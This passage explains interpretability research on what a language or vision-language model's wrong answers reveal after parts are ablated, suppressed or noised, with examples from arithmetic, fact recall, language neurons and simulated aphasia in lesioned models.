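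Two removals from the same model, on the same sums, produced opposite errors, which is stronger evidence than either error alone. Models with nothing removed make both kinds of error. On the same kind of sums, 93% of the errors made by GPT-J, another language model, were multiples of ten, as were all of GPT-4's. Small errors appeared when Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on sums from scratch, without its earlier training on general text. That model developed no short waves, got 94.44% of the sums right and never missed by more than 2. Like the classifiers that never saw an automobile, it shows what a network answers when it has never learned the step.

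The short waves seem to come from how the model learned to represent numbers during training on general text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, a smaller relative, on sums from scratch, it reached only 53.95% accuracy. It reached 100% when they gave it number embeddings from the general-purpose model and trained everything else from scratch.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

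Claude 3.5 Haiku, a later model that Anthropic released in 2024, divides a task in a similar way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how it adds 36 and 59. They found that one route estimates the size of the sum and another works out its last digit.

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a question with consecutive steps. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They found learned features for Texas and for the idea of a capital. The model answered "Texas" when they suppressed the "capital" features, and named the capitals of other states when they suppressed the "Texas" features.

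Each wrong answer reflects one step but not the other. "Texas" is the result of the first step without the second. The capital of another state is the right kind of answer, but for the wrong state. We would not expect either answer if the removal had only disrupted the model in a general way.

In another experiment, the model had to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for the word "rabbit" became active before the second line began, and the model ended that line with "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". The new word still rhymes, so the suppression removed one planned ending but not the need for a rhyme. The earlier words in the line also changed, which suggests that the model had been writing towards the planned word.

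These interventions went further than ablation. In the Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues set the features to a negative multiple of their original values, so that features which had supported an answer now counted against it. If a feature added 2 points to "Austin" and the next answer was 3 points behind, removing the feature would leave "Austin" in front, but reversing it would not. The new answers are therefore good evidence of what the features represent, but weaker evidence that the model would have answered wrongly if the features had only been removed.

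### When a model loses English

The same problem arises with language neurons, which are active mainly in one or two languages. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) looked for these neurons in several models. They then put 70 English questions to Llama-3.1-8B while suppressing the neurons for each language in turn.

When Gurgurov and colleagues suppressed the model's English neurons, it switched to Spanish, French and, in a few cases, Russian. When they suppressed the French neurons as well, it answered mainly in Russian, with some Italian, Spanish and Arabic. Suppressing Spanish, Italian and Portuguese too led to replies in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. When they also suppressed German, Russian and Arabic, the model switched to Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. Some replies were still in English, Spanish and French throughout. Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter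 model, behaved similarly but fell back on languages in a slightly different order.

Each new language had the most support left, like the runner-up in the leopard example. This gives no reason to think that English neurons have anything to do with Spanish. The order of the languages also depends on what else each suppression removed. Related languages share many neurons, so suppressing French may have weakened Spanish and Italian too, which could help explain why Russian came next.

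Setting the neurons to zero did not produce this effect, so Gurgurov and colleagues had to set them to −1 in Llama-3.1 and to −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo. A negative value adds the opposite of a neuron's usual output to the residual stream, so the fallback shows what happens when something pushes the model away from English. Someone who had only set the neurons to zero would have concluded that they hardly matter.

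A different experiment suggests that the neurons associated with a language do affect which language a model replies in, but don't decide it alone. Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 six simple questions in 21 languages and tried to make it reply in another language by adding that language's typical neuron activity. This worked 43.3% of the time, and 55.4% of the time when they also set the neurons for the question's language to zero. Zeroing evidently weakened the original language, but often changed the language of the reply only when another language's activity was also added.

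Gurgurov and colleagues identified the language of each reply but left the quality of the replies to later work. To conclude that the model lost only English, we would also need to know whether its Spanish and Russian replies answered the questions as well as its English ones.

### What a strawberry looks like and what it usually looks like

In some experiments, the researchers know in advance which wrong answer to look for. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed 467 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, to models that accept both pictures and text. They asked two questions about each: what colour the strawberry in the picture is, and what colour a strawberry usually is. The right answer is blue to the first question and red to the second.

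The models often answered "blue" to both questions. They got the question about the usual colour right only 17.7% to 55.7% of the time, depending on the model. Lietzow and colleagues therefore kept only the pictures on which a model got both questions right, which left 73 to 212 pictures per model.

To find the heads responsible, they ran a model on the same picture with each question and copied the output of one attention head from one run into the other. If this moved the two colours' scores much closer to those of the other run, they counted the head as promoting the choice. They found 8 to 24 such heads in each of five models. They then set these heads' outputs to zero at the position where the model produces its answer, and counted how often the answer changed to the other colour.

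| Model | Remembered colour changes to seen colour | Seen colour changes to remembered colour | Remembered colour changes when only the strongest head is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 84.9% | 1.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 68.4% | 2.4% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0% | 7.5% | 26.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9% | 0.8% | 58.7% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7% | 1.7% | 18.1% |

Without these heads, the models usually answered "blue", the colour in the picture, when asked about strawberries in general. Removing the heads hardly affected the answer when the question was about the picture, so "blue" came from the rest of the model, where it was already competing with "red". As in the truck example from the first section, the new answer shows which evidence was left.

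The removed heads could have had at least two roles: supplying the fact that strawberries are red, or carrying the instruction to ignore the picture. Removing them should produce "blue" in either case. Lietzow and colleagues separated the two by looking at what each head wrote into the residual stream. A few heads in late layers wrote the answer colours directly. Most of the others had strong effects without doing this, so they probably influence which information later components use. The removal therefore seems to have taken away, among other things, the model's ability to answer the two questions differently.

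Lietzow and colleagues found most of the same heads when they repeated the search with other odd pictures, such as a snowplough clearing sand, so the heads were not specific to colour. Removing them changed 38% to 59% of the answers from memory and 4% to 14% of the answers from the picture. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the five models.

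The claim that these models follow the picture by default needs qualifying, because seen answers also depend on particular heads in at least some models. The search compared two questions about one picture, so it was more likely to find heads that respond to the question. When Lietzow and colleagues compared two pictures with the same question, they found a partly different set of heads. Removing those heads changed up to 40.6% of the seen answers in Qwen-VL 3B, but only 1.8% in PaliGemma 10B.

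### Answers that change only when a group is removed

In Qwen-VL 7B, removing all 21 promoting heads changed the answer on about 145 of 212 pictures. For about 124 of those 145 (85.5%), removing any single head left the answer unchanged. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was only about 41 of 116 pictures (35.3%), because removing one particular head was often enough to change the answer. A researcher who tested heads one at a time would have found a strong candidate in PaliGemma 3B and very little in Qwen-VL 7B.

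The answer can stay the same after a head is removed even if later parts don't make up for the loss. Removing one head typically cut the lead of the remembered colour by 0.2 to 1.7 points. If "red" leads "blue" by 3 points and each of ten heads contributes 0.5 points to that lead, removing any one of them leaves "red" in front, while removing seven makes the answer "blue". The appendix describes the unchanged answers as compensated, but the figures would be the same if the lead were too large for one head to overturn.

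### Which wrong facts should a model give?

Recalling a fact may also depend on several contributions, each too weak to produce the answer alone. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) studied how Pythia-2.8b, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, completes sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". The study used 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as the country a building is in or the sport a person plays.

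They worked out which words each attention head directly supports and separated the support that comes from the subject ("The Colosseum") from the support that comes from the relation ("is in the country of").

- Subject heads draw mainly on the subject. They raise the scores of things connected with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome, whatever the sentence asks for. A head that raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan does so even when the sentence asks for a country.
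- Relation heads draw mainly on the relation. They raise the scores of many countries, with little or no preference for Italy.
- Mixed heads do both.

The MLPs also raise the scores of many countries at the last position. Only Italy is both a country and connected with the Colosseum, so only Italy gets the full sum. Across all prompts, subject heads contributed 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%, not counting several components that lower that score.

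If this account is right, it predicts which wrong answers should follow a removal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all the evidence from the subject and all the evidence from the relation add up as follows:

| Answer | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Rome | 2.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Albania | 0.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Without the evidence from the relation, Rome has the highest score, 2.2, and the model gives a true fact about the Colosseum that doesn't answer the question. Without the evidence from the subject, Albania scores highest, at 2.6, which is the right kind of answer but for the wrong building. Similarly, a model missing the relation evidence might complete "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of" with "NBA" or "Lakers", and one missing the subject evidence might answer "tennis".

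Chughtai and colleagues removed each kind of head but reported only the loss, which is larger the less probability the model gives the right answer. The loss rose in every case. For sentences about the country a building is in, it corresponds to a typical probability for the right country of about 60% in the intact model, about 17% without the direct contribution of the subject heads, and about 2% without that of the relation heads. Both kinds of head therefore matter to the right answer, but we can't tell from the loss whether the lost probability went to Rome or to Albania.

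Both wrong answers already ranked just behind the correct one in the intact model. "Albania" came second and "Rome" third for the Colosseum, and "Belgium" came second and "Paris" third for the Eiffel Tower. Almost any disturbance might therefore produce some answers of each type. A fair test would compare the two removals on the same prompts. Answers like "Rome" should become more common without the relation heads, and answers like "Albania" more common without the subject heads. Measuring only the difference between Italy and Spain would miss the effect of removing the relation heads, since the relation supports both countries about equally. Chughtai and colleagues point out that earlier work on how models complete a sentence with a name had a similar gap.

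The prediction also applies only if the removal takes away enough of the support for countries. Removing the relation heads leaves the mixed heads and the MLPs, which also favour countries, so Italy could remain the top prediction or another country could replace it. Larger models may mix information from the subject and the relation further. In Pythia-6.9b, a relation head for sports favoured basketball for Michael Jordan. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped the words of the relation from drawing information from the name, the head favoured the same sports for every player. Removing this head from the ordinary model would therefore also take away some of the evidence from the subject.

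The Dallas experiment in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closest to testing the additive account. Suppressing "capital" features made the model answer "Texas", which is connected with Dallas but isn't a capital. Suppressing "Texas" features made it answer with the capitals of other states. Both results fit the additive account, but the experiment used a two-step question and reversed features instead of removing heads.

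### Removing a relation from a model

In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that could have tested the prediction on a larger scale. They studied 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a person's father, in two versions of Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For each relation, they picked the 3,000 neurons whose activity best distinguished sentences about that relation from sentences about others (about 0.4% of the neurons they considered in the smaller model). They set these neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 other facts with the same relation. These facts were about different subjects, so a loss of accuracy could not come from neurons for particular people or companies.

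Accuracy fell on most relations when their neurons were removed, while removing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. On the additive account, a model that has lost the relation should still have information about the subject. Without the chief-executive relation, it should answer a question about Nvidia's chief executive with something else connected with Nvidia, such as a product. If it instead named the head of another company, the neurons would seem to carry information about the subject too, or the removal would have done more damage than intended.

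Liu and colleagues compared the first two tokens of each answer with those of the correct answer and reported only accuracy. They could have found out what kinds of wrong answers the model gave by sorting them into facts about the same subject, answers of the right type, and neither.

One of their results fits the additive account. In both models, removing the neurons for chief executives slightly improved accuracy on the cities where companies have their headquarters. If a company's name raises the scores of several facts about it, lowering the chief executive's score would make the model more likely to choose the city when asked for it. But removing the neurons for one relation also damaged others that seem to have little in common with it. In both models, removing the neurons for the constellation a star belongs to affected answers about the continent a landmark is on.

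The number of neurons removed mattered, as the number of heads did in Qwen-VL 7B. The smaller model answered 103 test questions across the 12 relations correctly with the top 1,000 neurons removed, but incorrectly with all 3,000 removed. When Liu and colleagues removed only the other 2,000, 25 of the 103 answers became wrong. Of the sets they tried, only the full 3,000 made the model get the remaining 78 wrong. The effect of removing neurons also varies by relation. Removing 50 neurons lowered accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, whereas accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% after 50,000 were removed.

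### Neurons that change only confidence

Some components affect every answer, so we learn little about content from the answer a model gives without them. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied two kinds of these components in the last layer of several language models.

One kind of neuron is called an entropy neuron. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens, so high entropy means low confidence. Entropy neurons write large outputs into the residual stream, but in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, so they have hardly any direct effect on a particular token's score. They do increase the overall size of the residual stream. Before the unembedding, the model divides the stream by a factor that grows with its size, so all the scores shrink together.

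In the leopard example, halving the scores of 6.0, 5.2, 3.1 and −1 would lower the probability of leopard from 66% to 52% and raise that of house cat from 4% to 12%, but leopard would still be the answer. In Llama-2 7B, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activation of one last-layer neuron at a time with its average. For one group of neurons, this changed the model's confidence but rarely its prediction.

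When a passage repeats itself, a model can become very sure of what comes next. In GPT-2 Small, one entropy neuron became more active in such passages and limited this confidence. Holding the neuron at its usual level reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron makes correct predictions slightly less confident and reduces the penalty when the model is confidently wrong. Without it, the model may make the same mistake with more confidence, a change that would not show up in a record of how many wrong answers the model gave or what they were.

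Removing other components can change confidence through the same mechanism. Attention heads called induction heads detect repeated text and predict that it will continue as before. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled three of them in GPT-2 Small, the activity of this entropy neuron fell almost to its level on text that had not yet repeated. Without such heads, the model loses their evidence for the next word, and its confidence also changes.

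The other kind are token-frequency neurons, which do alter the order of the scores. They raise or lower each token's score according to how common the token is:

*change in a token's score = c × (log of the token's frequency − the average log frequency)*

The value of *c* depends on the neuron and on how active it is. In Pythia-410m, one of these neurons lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. On average, the model overpredicts common tokens, so the neuron brings its predictions closer to the true frequencies.

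Suppose that after "The Colosseum is in", a model gives "Rome" a score of 5.0 and "the" a score of 4.6. Suppose also that "the" is 500 times as common as "Rome", and that this neuron contributes to the scores with a *c* of −0.1. Removing the neuron raises "the" by 0.1 × log 500, or about 0.6 points, relative to "Rome", so "the" becomes the answer. As these invented numbers show, a model can stop naming the right city after losing a neuron that has nothing to do with cities. Common words would also gain on prompts about other subjects, so testing those prompts would keep us from mistaking the change for a failure to recall where the Colosseum is.

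A model can also predict a common word when the removed component did carry specific information. Stolfo and colleagues found that the less confident Pythia-410m is, the closer its predictions are to the plain frequencies of tokens. Removing evidence for "Rome" may therefore lower the model's confidence and make "the" more likely. Because "the" is a likely continuation of many sentences, it reveals little about which evidence was lost, whereas "Albania" would show that the model was still predicting a country, and "Paris" a city.

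## Can the kind of error identify the damaged part?

Since the nineteenth century, neuropsychologists have used the mistakes people make after a brain injury to infer what the injured region normally does. Much of their evidence comes from aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. People with aphasia commonly have trouble finding words, so assessments usually ask them to name pictures.

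One such test, the Philadelphia Naming Test, has 175 pictures and seven types of answer. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the types with a picture of a butterfly.

| Type of answer | Relation to the right word | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The same word | butterfly |
| Semantic error | Related meaning | moth |
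| Formal error | A real word with a similar sound | buttercup |
| Mixed error | Related meaning and similar sound | dragonfly |
| Unrelated error | A real word with neither | table |
| Neologism | Not a word | flitterfly |
| No response | No name at all | silence or a description |

Someone who calls a butterfly a "moth" seems to have recognised the kind of animal but picked the wrong word, while someone who calls it a "buttercup" seems to have had part of the word's sound available. If damage to one region led mainly to errors like "moth" and damage to another mainly to errors like "buttercup", the two regions would appear to do different things.

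Working backwards from an error to the damaged part is harder, because we also need to know how often damage elsewhere causes the same error. For two candidate parts, A and B, the rule is:

*odds of damage to A rather than B, given the error = odds beforehand × P(error after damage to A) / P(error after damage to B)*

Suppose either A or B has been damaged, with equal probability, and semantic errors make up 30% of answers after damage to A and 20% after damage to B. A single semantic error then raises the probability that A was damaged from 50% to 60%. The error rates differ clearly, but one answer is weak evidence of which part was damaged.

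### A small network that misread words

In artificial networks, researchers choose which part to damage, so they can check whether the kind of error identifies it. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, trace this approach to Hinton and Shallice (1991), whose *Lesioning an Attractor Network* reproduced errors typical of deep dyslexia. People with this reading disorder may read "apricot" as "peach", which is related in meaning but looks different, and they also confuse words that look alike.

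Hinton and Shallice trained a small network to take in the letters of 40 short words and produce each word's meaning as a list of features. Feedback connections repeatedly adjusted the network's first attempt until it settled on a stable pattern for that word, called an attractor. After damage, the network sometimes settled on the attractor for a different word, which could be similar in meaning, spelling or both.

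This mixture of errors appeared after damage to almost any part of the network. Even damage near the output, where the network represents meaning, sometimes made it confuse words that only looked alike. Words with similar spellings start the settling process from similar patterns, so if damage shifts the boundary between two attractors, a word that starts near the boundary can settle into the wrong one. Confusing similar spellings therefore didn't prove that the damage was in the part that handled letters. Under severe damage, the network could still choose the right category for some words it could no longer identify, much like the image classifiers in the simulation of visual degeneration.

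### Double dissociation

An injury may leave a patient unable to do one task but still able to do another. The first task may simply be harder, so that any injury would affect it first. If a second patient shows the opposite pattern, difficulty alone cannot explain both. Neuropsychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation, and have traditionally concluded from it that the tasks depend on separate parts of the brain, or modules.

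A network without separate modules can show the same pattern. Plaut and Shallice (1993) damaged a reading network that used the same connections for concrete and abstract words. Damage to the connections from letters to meaning caused more errors on abstract words than on concrete ones, while severe damage to the feedback connections had the opposite effect. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) analyses this result.

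An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the network reads a word correctly if the evidence for its meaning totals at least 7 points. An abstract word gets 9 points from the letters and 3 from the feedback, and a concrete word gets 6 from each.

| Damage | Abstract word | Concrete word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 + 3 = 12, right | 6 + 6 = 12, right |
| Letters lose 60% of their effect | 3.6 + 3 = 6.6, wrong | 2.4 + 6 = 8.4, right |
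| No feedback | 9, right | 6, wrong |

The double dissociation shows that the letters matter more to one word and the feedback more to the other. But both words depend on both sources of evidence, so it would be wrong to conclude that each source serves only one kind of word.

Plaut also compared lesions of the same size and location that differed only in which connections they happened to remove. Their effects varied enough to make it risky to draw conclusions from a single patient.

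The two removals from GPT-2-XL in the previous section are also a double dissociation, because one made the model get the size of a sum wrong and the other made it get the last digit wrong. But the MLPs were not a module for size alone, since they also helped with the last digit.

### Adding noise to a model that names pictures

Yang and colleagues gave the naming test to LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts both pictures and text. One network converts the picture into a form that a 40-layer language model with 13 billion parameters can use to produce the name. The intact model named 158 of the 175 pictures correctly. Yang and colleagues used only these 158 pictures to compare the model with patients, so every error in the comparison was one the intact model had not made. They then scaled the counts up to 175.

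For each run, they picked one layer of the language model and a random 10% to 100% of the 5,120 positions in its internal list of numbers. They then changed every weight in the layer that belonged to those positions:

*new weight = old weight × (1 + ε)*

Here *ε* is a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. Yang and colleagues tested all 4,000 combinations of 40 layers, ten proportions and ten noise levels. They ran each combination with 50 random seeds, for a total of 200,000 runs.

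Disturbing the weights with noise differs from ablation because the weights still pass on information about the picture, though in a distorted form. At the lowest noise level, about 18% of the disturbed weights change sign and so have the opposite effect, and about 31% do at the highest. In earlier tests with 81 patients, Yang and colleagues also tried setting the weights to zero, which reproduced the patients' errors less well.

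A separate classifier, which agreed with human experts on 89% of answers, sorted the model's answers into the seven types. As noise in one of the last ten layers grew, the model first made semantic errors and later produced nonwords. With noise in one of the first ten layers, it quickly produced nonwords or gave no name at all. In individual runs, the model called peas "corn" and a tractor "sassd".

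As in the image classifiers, the order in the late layers probably arises because mild damage lets only the closest alternatives, here words with related meanings, replace the right answer. If so, semantic errors are as much a sign of mild damage as of damage in a particular place.

The table breaks down the errors by type, for the average of 278 patients and for the model. The model's figures cover all 4,000 settings and 185 pictures, including some pictures that the intact model got wrong.

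| Type of error | Patients | Noisy model |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 41.6% | 45.2% |
| Formal | 22.0% | 3.5% |
| Neologism | 15.2% | 35.1% |
| Unrelated | 11.6% | 10.7% |
| Semantic | 7.9% | 3.9% |
| Mixed | 1.7% | 1.6% |

The noisy model rarely made formal errors, such as "buttercup" for "butterfly". Even in the layer where they were most common, they made up only about 8% of answers, compared with an average of 38% among the patients who mainly made errors of this type. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model does not organise its vocabulary by sound, so a disturbed word usually becomes a nonword rather than a similar-sounding real word. Their example of a formal error, "Pair" for a picture of a pear, would be a correct answer if a patient said it aloud.

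### Matching 278 patients

Yang and colleagues then looked for a setting that reproduced each patient's counts of all seven types of answer. To decide how close the counts had to be, they used the results of 156 people who had taken the test twice. A count matched if it differed from the patient's by no more than two standard deviations of the variation between tests. This allowed a difference of about 16 correct answers or 23 neologisms. The average patient produced 14 neologisms, so a model that produced none would still match the average patient on that count.

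The search found a run that matched at least six of the seven types for 97.8% of patients, and all seven for 79.5%. Four of the six patients with no run matching at least six types mainly made formal errors. The success rate depends heavily on how much searching is allowed.

| How the run was chosen | At least six types matched | All seven matched |
|---|---|---|
| Best run for each patient | 97.8% | 79.5% |
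| Same setting, median of 50 seeds | 55.8% | 37.4% |
| Best of five random settings | 34.9% | not reported |
| One random setting | 13.4% | not reported |

Even a profile that one run in 10,000 reproduced would turn up about 20 times in 200,000 runs. The median over seeds is a fairer measure of a setting's usual behavior, although the search had still picked the setting for its best run.

Yang and colleagues checked whether the model's combinations of errors fit the patients better than artificial combinations with similar overall statistics. The best of five artificial profiles matched at least six error types for 25.8% of patients, compared with 34.9% for five real settings. When the threshold was lowered to five types, the real settings had no advantage. It is unclear what the advantage at six types measures, because according to the paper's main text the artificial profiles ignore the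 correlations between error types, but according to its supplement they preserve them.

A match shows that noise in a given layer can produce a patient's pattern of errors. To locate damage from that pattern, we would also need to know that noise in other layers cannot produce it. Yang and colleagues report evidence against this. They matched one patient with noise in layer 34 under one rule for choosing the setting, and with noise in layer 10 under another. For the other five patients whose settings they list, the two rules also picked different layers, one to eight layers apart.

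The choice of units within a layer made little difference to the overall result. When Yang and colleagues restricted the noise to the units that the naming task engaged most, the typical run matched at least six types for 58.3% of patients, compared with 59.4% without the restriction. For 264 of the 278 patients, the same layer, proportion and noise level gave the best match. If the match had depended on damaging special language units, the restriction should have changed the result more.

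Yang and colleagues accordingly treat the settings as a description of the errors and make no claim about where a patient's brain is damaged. They could test the settings further by choosing the one that best fits a patient's answers to half of the pictures and checking how well it predicts the answers to the other half. Accurate predictions would be evidence about location only if settings in other layers predicted those answers less well.

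### Attention damage and feed-forward damage

Roll and colleagues started from the damage and asked which symptoms followed. They used five language models with about one billion parameters each. In each test, they set 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. They tested seven matrices, four in attention and three in the feed-forward block. The damaged models answered 20 prompts, such as describing a childhood memory or repeating a sentence, and another language model checked the answers for 21 symptoms of aphasia.

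At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage. Feed-forward damage more often led to unclear meaning, stock phrases and answers that strayed from the topic, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and the form of words. When Roll and colleagues removed one feed-forward matrix from the first layer of a Gemma model, the model wrote "the" over and over.

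They measured the overall difference by squaring the differences between the 21 symptom rates, adding them up and taking the square root. The result was 3.7 percentage points, or 8.1 when they removed whole matrices. This is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Moving from one level of damage to the next, for example from 50% to 75%, typically also changed the symptoms by 3.7 points.

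Roll and colleagues also trained a classifier to infer from a single damaged model's symptom rates whether the damage was in attention or in the feed-forward block. On models it had not seen in training, it was right 55.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The average symptoms after the two kinds of damage differ reliably, but the symptoms of one damaged model give little indication of which kind it has.

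When Roll and colleagues removed the key matrices, which help attention choose where to look, from the first 13 layers of the Gemma model, the average length of its answers fell from 27.4 to 2.9. For comparison, removing the same number of weights at random left the average at 27.3. Removing the key matrices was clearly more harmful, but removals of equal size can differ greatly in how much they harm a model, and greater harm may produce different errors wherever the damage is.

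A closer comparison paired 96 cases of feed-forward damage with cases of attention damage that changed the model's predictions and final residual stream by about the same amount. The paired symptoms still differed by a median of 27 points, but two cases of attention damage might differ by nearly as much. In a smaller check, symptoms from damage to the key matrix and damage to a feed-forward matrix differed by 17.3 points on average. When only the random choice of weights within the same matrix changed, the symptoms still differed by 13.5 points.

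Some of the symptoms had little to do with the damage. The models repeated themselves in 43.4% of answers, compared with 10.9% of texts from people with and without aphasia. But on prompts that asked for a description or story, the average rate of repetition, stock phrases and straying from the topic was 33.4% in damaged models and 32.3% in intact ones. Roll and colleagues had each model always choose the most probable next token, which encourages repetition. If they had counted only prompts that the intact model answered without symptoms, as in the definition of the destination of errors, they would probably have excluded most of this repetition.

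The two studies also link nonwords to damage at different depths. In the models that Roll and colleagues tested, nonwords were most common after damage to the first half of the layers. Yang and colleagues found them in LLaVA mostly after adding strong noise to the last third. The models, tasks and kinds of damage all differed, so both results may be right, but a nonword is not a general sign of early or late damage.

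### Damaging chosen experts

Mixture-of-experts models seem better suited to this kind of inference because they consist of many separable parts. Each layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. OLMoE, for example, has 16 layers with 64 experts each, and the router picks eight per layer.

In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used OLMoE to imitate two forms of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and with broken grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Wang and colleagues replaced the weights of one expert at a time with random values and tested the model on grammar and on judging whether sentences have similar meanings. They then damaged the experts that mattered most to one of the two tests.

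After damage to the 10% of experts most important for grammar, the model's instructions for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich contained the word "classic" five times in a row. After damage to the 20% most important for meaning, it produced the phrase "understand the process of a process". These answers resemble the two forms of aphasia, but Roll and colleagues found that repetition is common in damaged language models generally, so it is weak evidence of a specific loss of grammar.

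The two groups of experts also overlapped. Damaging any one of 551 experts lowered the score for meaning, and damaging any one of 1,020 lowered the score for grammar. Since the model has only 1,024 experts, at least 547 must have affected both scores. Wang and colleagues left out four experts that ranked near the top for both tests. But they did not report how damaging the grammar experts affected the score for meaning, or how damaging the meaning experts affected the score for grammar, so the experiment doesn't show a double dissociation. They also did not compare the results with damage to random experts.

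Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added this comparison in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*. They trained copies of OLMoE on transcripts of patients with either form of aphasia and identified the experts that contributed most to the training. They then damaged up to 2% (about 20) of the experts in the original model. They did the same with groups of neurons in OLMo, a similar model without experts.

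Damage to the chosen parts lowered the models' scores on a text version of a standard aphasia test more than random damage of equal size did. In OLMoE, damage to the Wernicke experts lowered the score faster than damage to the Broca experts did. In OLMo, the scores for the two groups became similar as the damage grew.

This score measures the overall severity of the impairment. It shows that the chosen experts matter more than random ones and that the two groups differ in importance, but not that losing them causes different kinds of errors. The paper's evidence for different kinds of errors comes from answers to a single question, "How are you today?" OLMoE answered only "Yes" after damage to the Broca experts and "YES, I am doing well today" after random damage. The shorter answer fits Broca's aphasia, but it could also result from more severe damage. A better comparison would choose random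 experts whose removal lowers the score by the same amount and compare the answers to many questions.

### A network that repeats words

The link between the kind of error and the damaged part is clearer in a much smaller network. Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, trained a network to take in the sounds of a word one at a time and then reproduce them. The network has two halves, an encoder that takes in the word and a decoder that produces it. It learned 30,000 English words perfectly and also correctly repeated 97.25% of the invented words in a test set.

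Dager and colleagues set the output of one unit at a time to zero and tested the network on 1,200 real and invented words. They were looking for the double dissociation seen in patients, some of whom have more trouble with familiar words and others with new ones. Psychologists usually explain this pattern with two routes through the brain, one that retrieves known words and one that converts sounds directly into speech. Each removal affected both kinds of word about equally or affected invented words somewhat more. The intact network already did worse on invented words, so this single dissociation is not evidence of two routes.

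Removing unit 49 or unit 31 had an unusually large effect, and each removal caused a different kind of error. Without unit 49, the network failed on up to 80% of words, mainly because it stopped too early. It shortened "fishing" to "fish" and left the last sound off "framework". Without unit 31, it usually produced the whole word but replaced some sounds or put them in the wrong order, often by swapping vowels.

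In this network, words that stop too early are evidence that unit 49 was removed. Dager and colleagues also removed each of the other units on its own, and none of those removals caused this error nearly as often. The inference holds only when a single unit is removed, since they did not test combinations or noise.

They also trained ten more networks from different random starting points. In each one, the most damaging removal again made the network stop too early, so the error is not specific to one training run. The units with large effects were almost always in the encoder, although the mistake appears only when the decoder produces the word. Each network had just two to four units whose removal affected more than 20% of its answers.

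## Why can removing an important part leave the answer unchanged?

Removing a component often causes few errors or none. Sometimes the component contributed little, or the right answer had a large lead over the alternatives. In other cases, as in the last row of the leopard table, a later component makes up for the loss. Researchers first documented this kind of compensation in a language model in 2022, while tracing how the model picks a name to finish a sentence.

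### Finishing a sentence with the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022; not the Wang group that damaged experts in OLMoE) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "While Mary and John were working at the office, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small is an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Over 100,000 such sentences, it scored the right name 3.56 points above the other name on average, and higher in 99.3% of them.

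A person could find the answer by listing the names so far, crossing out any that appears twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found a group of 26 attention heads that does much the same. The main steps are:

- Duplicate-token heads work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and add a signal that the name has appeared before, and where.
- S-inhibition heads work at the last word, "to". They pick up this signal and steer later heads away from "John", the subject (S) of the sentence.
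- Name-mover heads also work at "to". They attend to "Mary" and copy it, which raises its score.

GPT-2 small has three main name movers, which on average give 59% of their attention to the right name. To check that they copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among a name mover's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, attend to names in the same way but lower their scores.

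### Eight heads that take over

To find out whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names. The average still indicated that a name should come next, but not which name. To their surprise, the right name's lead over the other name fell by only 5%, or about 0.2 points.

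Wang and colleagues then measured the direct effects of the remaining heads again. Several heads that had contributed only slightly in the intact model were now the main contributors. They selected eight of these and called them backup name movers. Four behave much like the original three. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its score. The negative name movers now lowered the score of "Mary" less than before, and one of them began to raise it.

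Rushing and Nanda point out that some of these heads, though quiet in this task, copy names in the intact model on more varied text. The word "backup" is therefore misleading if it suggests a spare part that does nothing until something breaks.

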